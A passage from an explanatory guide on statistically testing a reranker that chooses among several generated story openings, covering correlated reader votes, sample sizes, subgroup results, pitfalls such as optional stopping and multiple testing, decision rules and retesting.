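If ten people read the same two openings, most may prefer the first because it happens to be better. Their votes are good evidence about that pair but weak evidence of how well the reranker does on other prompts.

Suppose $m$ readers judge each of $k$ pairs, and the votes of two readers on the same pair have a correlation of $r$. The votes are then worth only

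$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent comparisons. With the RankGen readers' κ of 0.35 as an estimate of $r$, their 600 votes were worth about 353. At the same correlation, the service would need these numbers to detect a 60% win rate:

| Readers per pair | Prompts | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 3 | 110 | 330 |
| 5 | 94 | 470 |
| 10 | 81 | 810 |

If prompts are plentiful, using one reader per prompt is cheapest. Extra readers are useful when prompts are scarce or when the developer wants to know how much readers disagree.

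Lee found that clustering made almost no difference in the Chatbot Arena data, but people there rarely judge the same prompt twice. In other data, standard errors can more than triple once they allow for repeated sampling of the same item, according to a 2024 result cited in *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent observations.

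Votes by the same reader are also related. If three people judged all 240 prompts, the result might reflect one person's fondness for long sentences. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) shows that ignoring such groups in human ratings makes false positives more common, and recommends mixed-effects models, which estimate how much results vary between readers and between items. The service uses 24 readers with ten prompts each and checks that the result does not depend on one or two readers. When a prompt has several votes or ratings, the developer can calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts, as Landesberg does.

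The invented results are:

| Reranker's pick compared with | Decided | Won by the pick | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another opening from the pool | 206 | 126 | 61% | 55–68% |
| One opening by the larger model | 204 | 118 | 58% | 51–65% |

The reranker beats a random choice and is probably better than the larger model at the same cost. However, the interval for the comparison with random choice includes win rates below the service's 60% minimum. Showing that the true win rate is above 60% would take a much larger test, unless the rate is far higher.

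### 6. Vary the number of candidates

The labelled pools also show what a smaller N would achieve. The developer estimates the average rating of the pick for random subsets of each pool, using the formula given earlier for drawing quality against pool size:

| Openings per prompt | Average rating of the pick | Gain over one opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.10 | – |
| 2 | 4.22 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4.32 | 0.22 |
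| 8 | 4.40 | 0.30 |

Four openings give almost three-quarters of the gain from eight and take half the compute. But the win rate with eight was only just above the minimum, so four would probably fall short. The service's operators might still prefer four if they accept a lower minimum to save compute.

To find out whether 16 or 32 openings would be better or worse, the developer would need larger labelled pools.

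### 7. Look at kinds of prompt separately and read the worst choices

An average can hide a kind of prompt on which the reranker does harm. Before the test, the developer sorted the prompts into three kinds:

| Kind of story | Decided | Won by the pick | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 80 | 54 | 68% | 57–78% |
| Fantasy and science fiction | 74 | 49 | 66% | 55–77% |
| Comic | 52 | 23 | 44% | 31–58% |

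The reranker may not make comic openings worse, since the interval for the comic result includes 50%. But the whole interval lies below 60%, so any gain is probably too small to justify generating the extra openings. Sorting the prompts beforehand matters because anyone who divides 240 prompts in enough ways will find a group with a bad result by chance.

The developer then reads the reranker's picks for the 20 development prompts where readers rated the pick furthest below the pool's average. Several of the comic picks explain their own jokes, which suggests that the reranker favors explanations. The developer can test this by adding an explanation to a good joke and seeing whether the reranker's score rises. Reading can also reveal faults that barely affect the average rating, such as an opening copied from a published novel.

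Even a careful reading can miss rare faults. If none of the 240 test picks has a serious fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles 10,000 prompts a day could return more than 100 seriously faulty openings.

### Three ways to get a false success

A developer who adjusts the reranker until it does well on certain prompts will partly fit it to the quirks of those prompts, so its results on them will overstate how well it does on new ones. The development prompts are for choosing the scorer, its instructions and N, and the test prompts are for a single final comparison. If the developer changes the reranker in response to the test results, the new version needs new test prompts.

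Trying many rerankers on one test set causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests 20 useless rerankers, each with a true win rate of 50%, on 200 independent comparisons each. The highest observed win rate will average about 57%, and there is a 40% chance that at least one reranker will appear significantly better than a random choice. The developer should choose the winner on the labelled pool and test only that one on fresh prompts.

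The third mistake is to keep checking the result and stop when it looks good. If the developer checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, a useless reranker will pass about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of comparisons in advance. If the developer wants one interim check halfway through, requiring a significance level of about 2.9% at both that check and the final one keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

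A developer who wants to check results continuously needs a stricter test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a threshold that remains valid however often the developer looks at the data. This stricter test can leave more comparisons unresolved. On one set of nine comparisons between neighbouring models, it left five unresolved, one more than an ordinary test.

Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a Bayesian version of this rule. The rule is much safer than stopping at a good result, because the width of the interval depends mainly on the number of comparisons and hardly at all on which method is ahead. The prompts must come in random order, and the result can be invalid if later prompts are chosen based on earlier results or if the model changes during the test.

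### Deciding what to do with the result

The service set these rules before the final comparison:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The interval against a random choice is above 50%, the win rate is at least 60%, and no cheaper or equally expensive method does as well | Use the reranker |
| The gain levels off or falls before N = 8 | Use a smaller N |
| The gain is large enough only for certain kinds of prompt, named in advance | Use it for those prompts |
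| The whole interval is below 60%, or a simpler method does as well | Reject it |
| Anything else | Collect more comparisons on fresh prompts, or do without it |

Serious faults override the table. For example, the service would reject a reranker that often picked copied openings, whatever its win rate, unless a separate check could remove those openings first.

These rules are deliberately strict. A reranker whose true win rate is exactly 60% will score below 60% in about half of tests and so fail the first rule. The service accepts that risk because such a reranker is barely worth its cost. For a cheaper reranker, the service might require only that the interval lie above 50%.

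In the example, the service uses the reranker to choose among eight openings for two kinds of story: realistic stories, and fantasy and science fiction. For comic stories, it generates a single opening. The service should not expect the 67% average win rate for the first two kinds to continue, because it dropped comic stories after seeing that they had the worst results, which may have been partly bad luck.

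### When to test again

The result applies to one combination of generator, prompts, scorer and readers. A change in any of them can change the gain, but some of the earlier work may still be usable:

| What changes | What the developer can reuse | What needs repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer, including a new version or new instructions for an LLM judge | The labelled pool | The replay, then a blind comparison on fresh prompts |
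| Generator, its instructions or its sampling settings | The development prompts | New candidates, new ratings and a new blind comparison |
| Kinds of prompt, such as a new genre or language | Results for the old kinds | All the steps for the new kind |
| Readers | The prompts and candidates | New ratings and a new blind comparison |

A reranker needs particularly careful testing when the generator improves. The new generator's openings may be so much better on average, and so much more alike, that a reranker that helped the old generator is no longer worth using. Checking first whether readers can tell the candidates apart takes little effort and can reveal this problem early.

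The labelled pool also becomes a less reliable test with reuse. Each time the developer uses it to choose between scorers, chance accounts for a little more of the winner's result, so it helps to add newly rated prompts regularly.

A company that provides a model online may update it without notice, and customers' requests drift over time. The service can watch for these changes by returning a random opening from the pool for a small share of prompts, say 5%, and recording how often customers keep the opening they receive. If customers start keeping the random openings as often as the reranker's picks, it is time to repeat the test.
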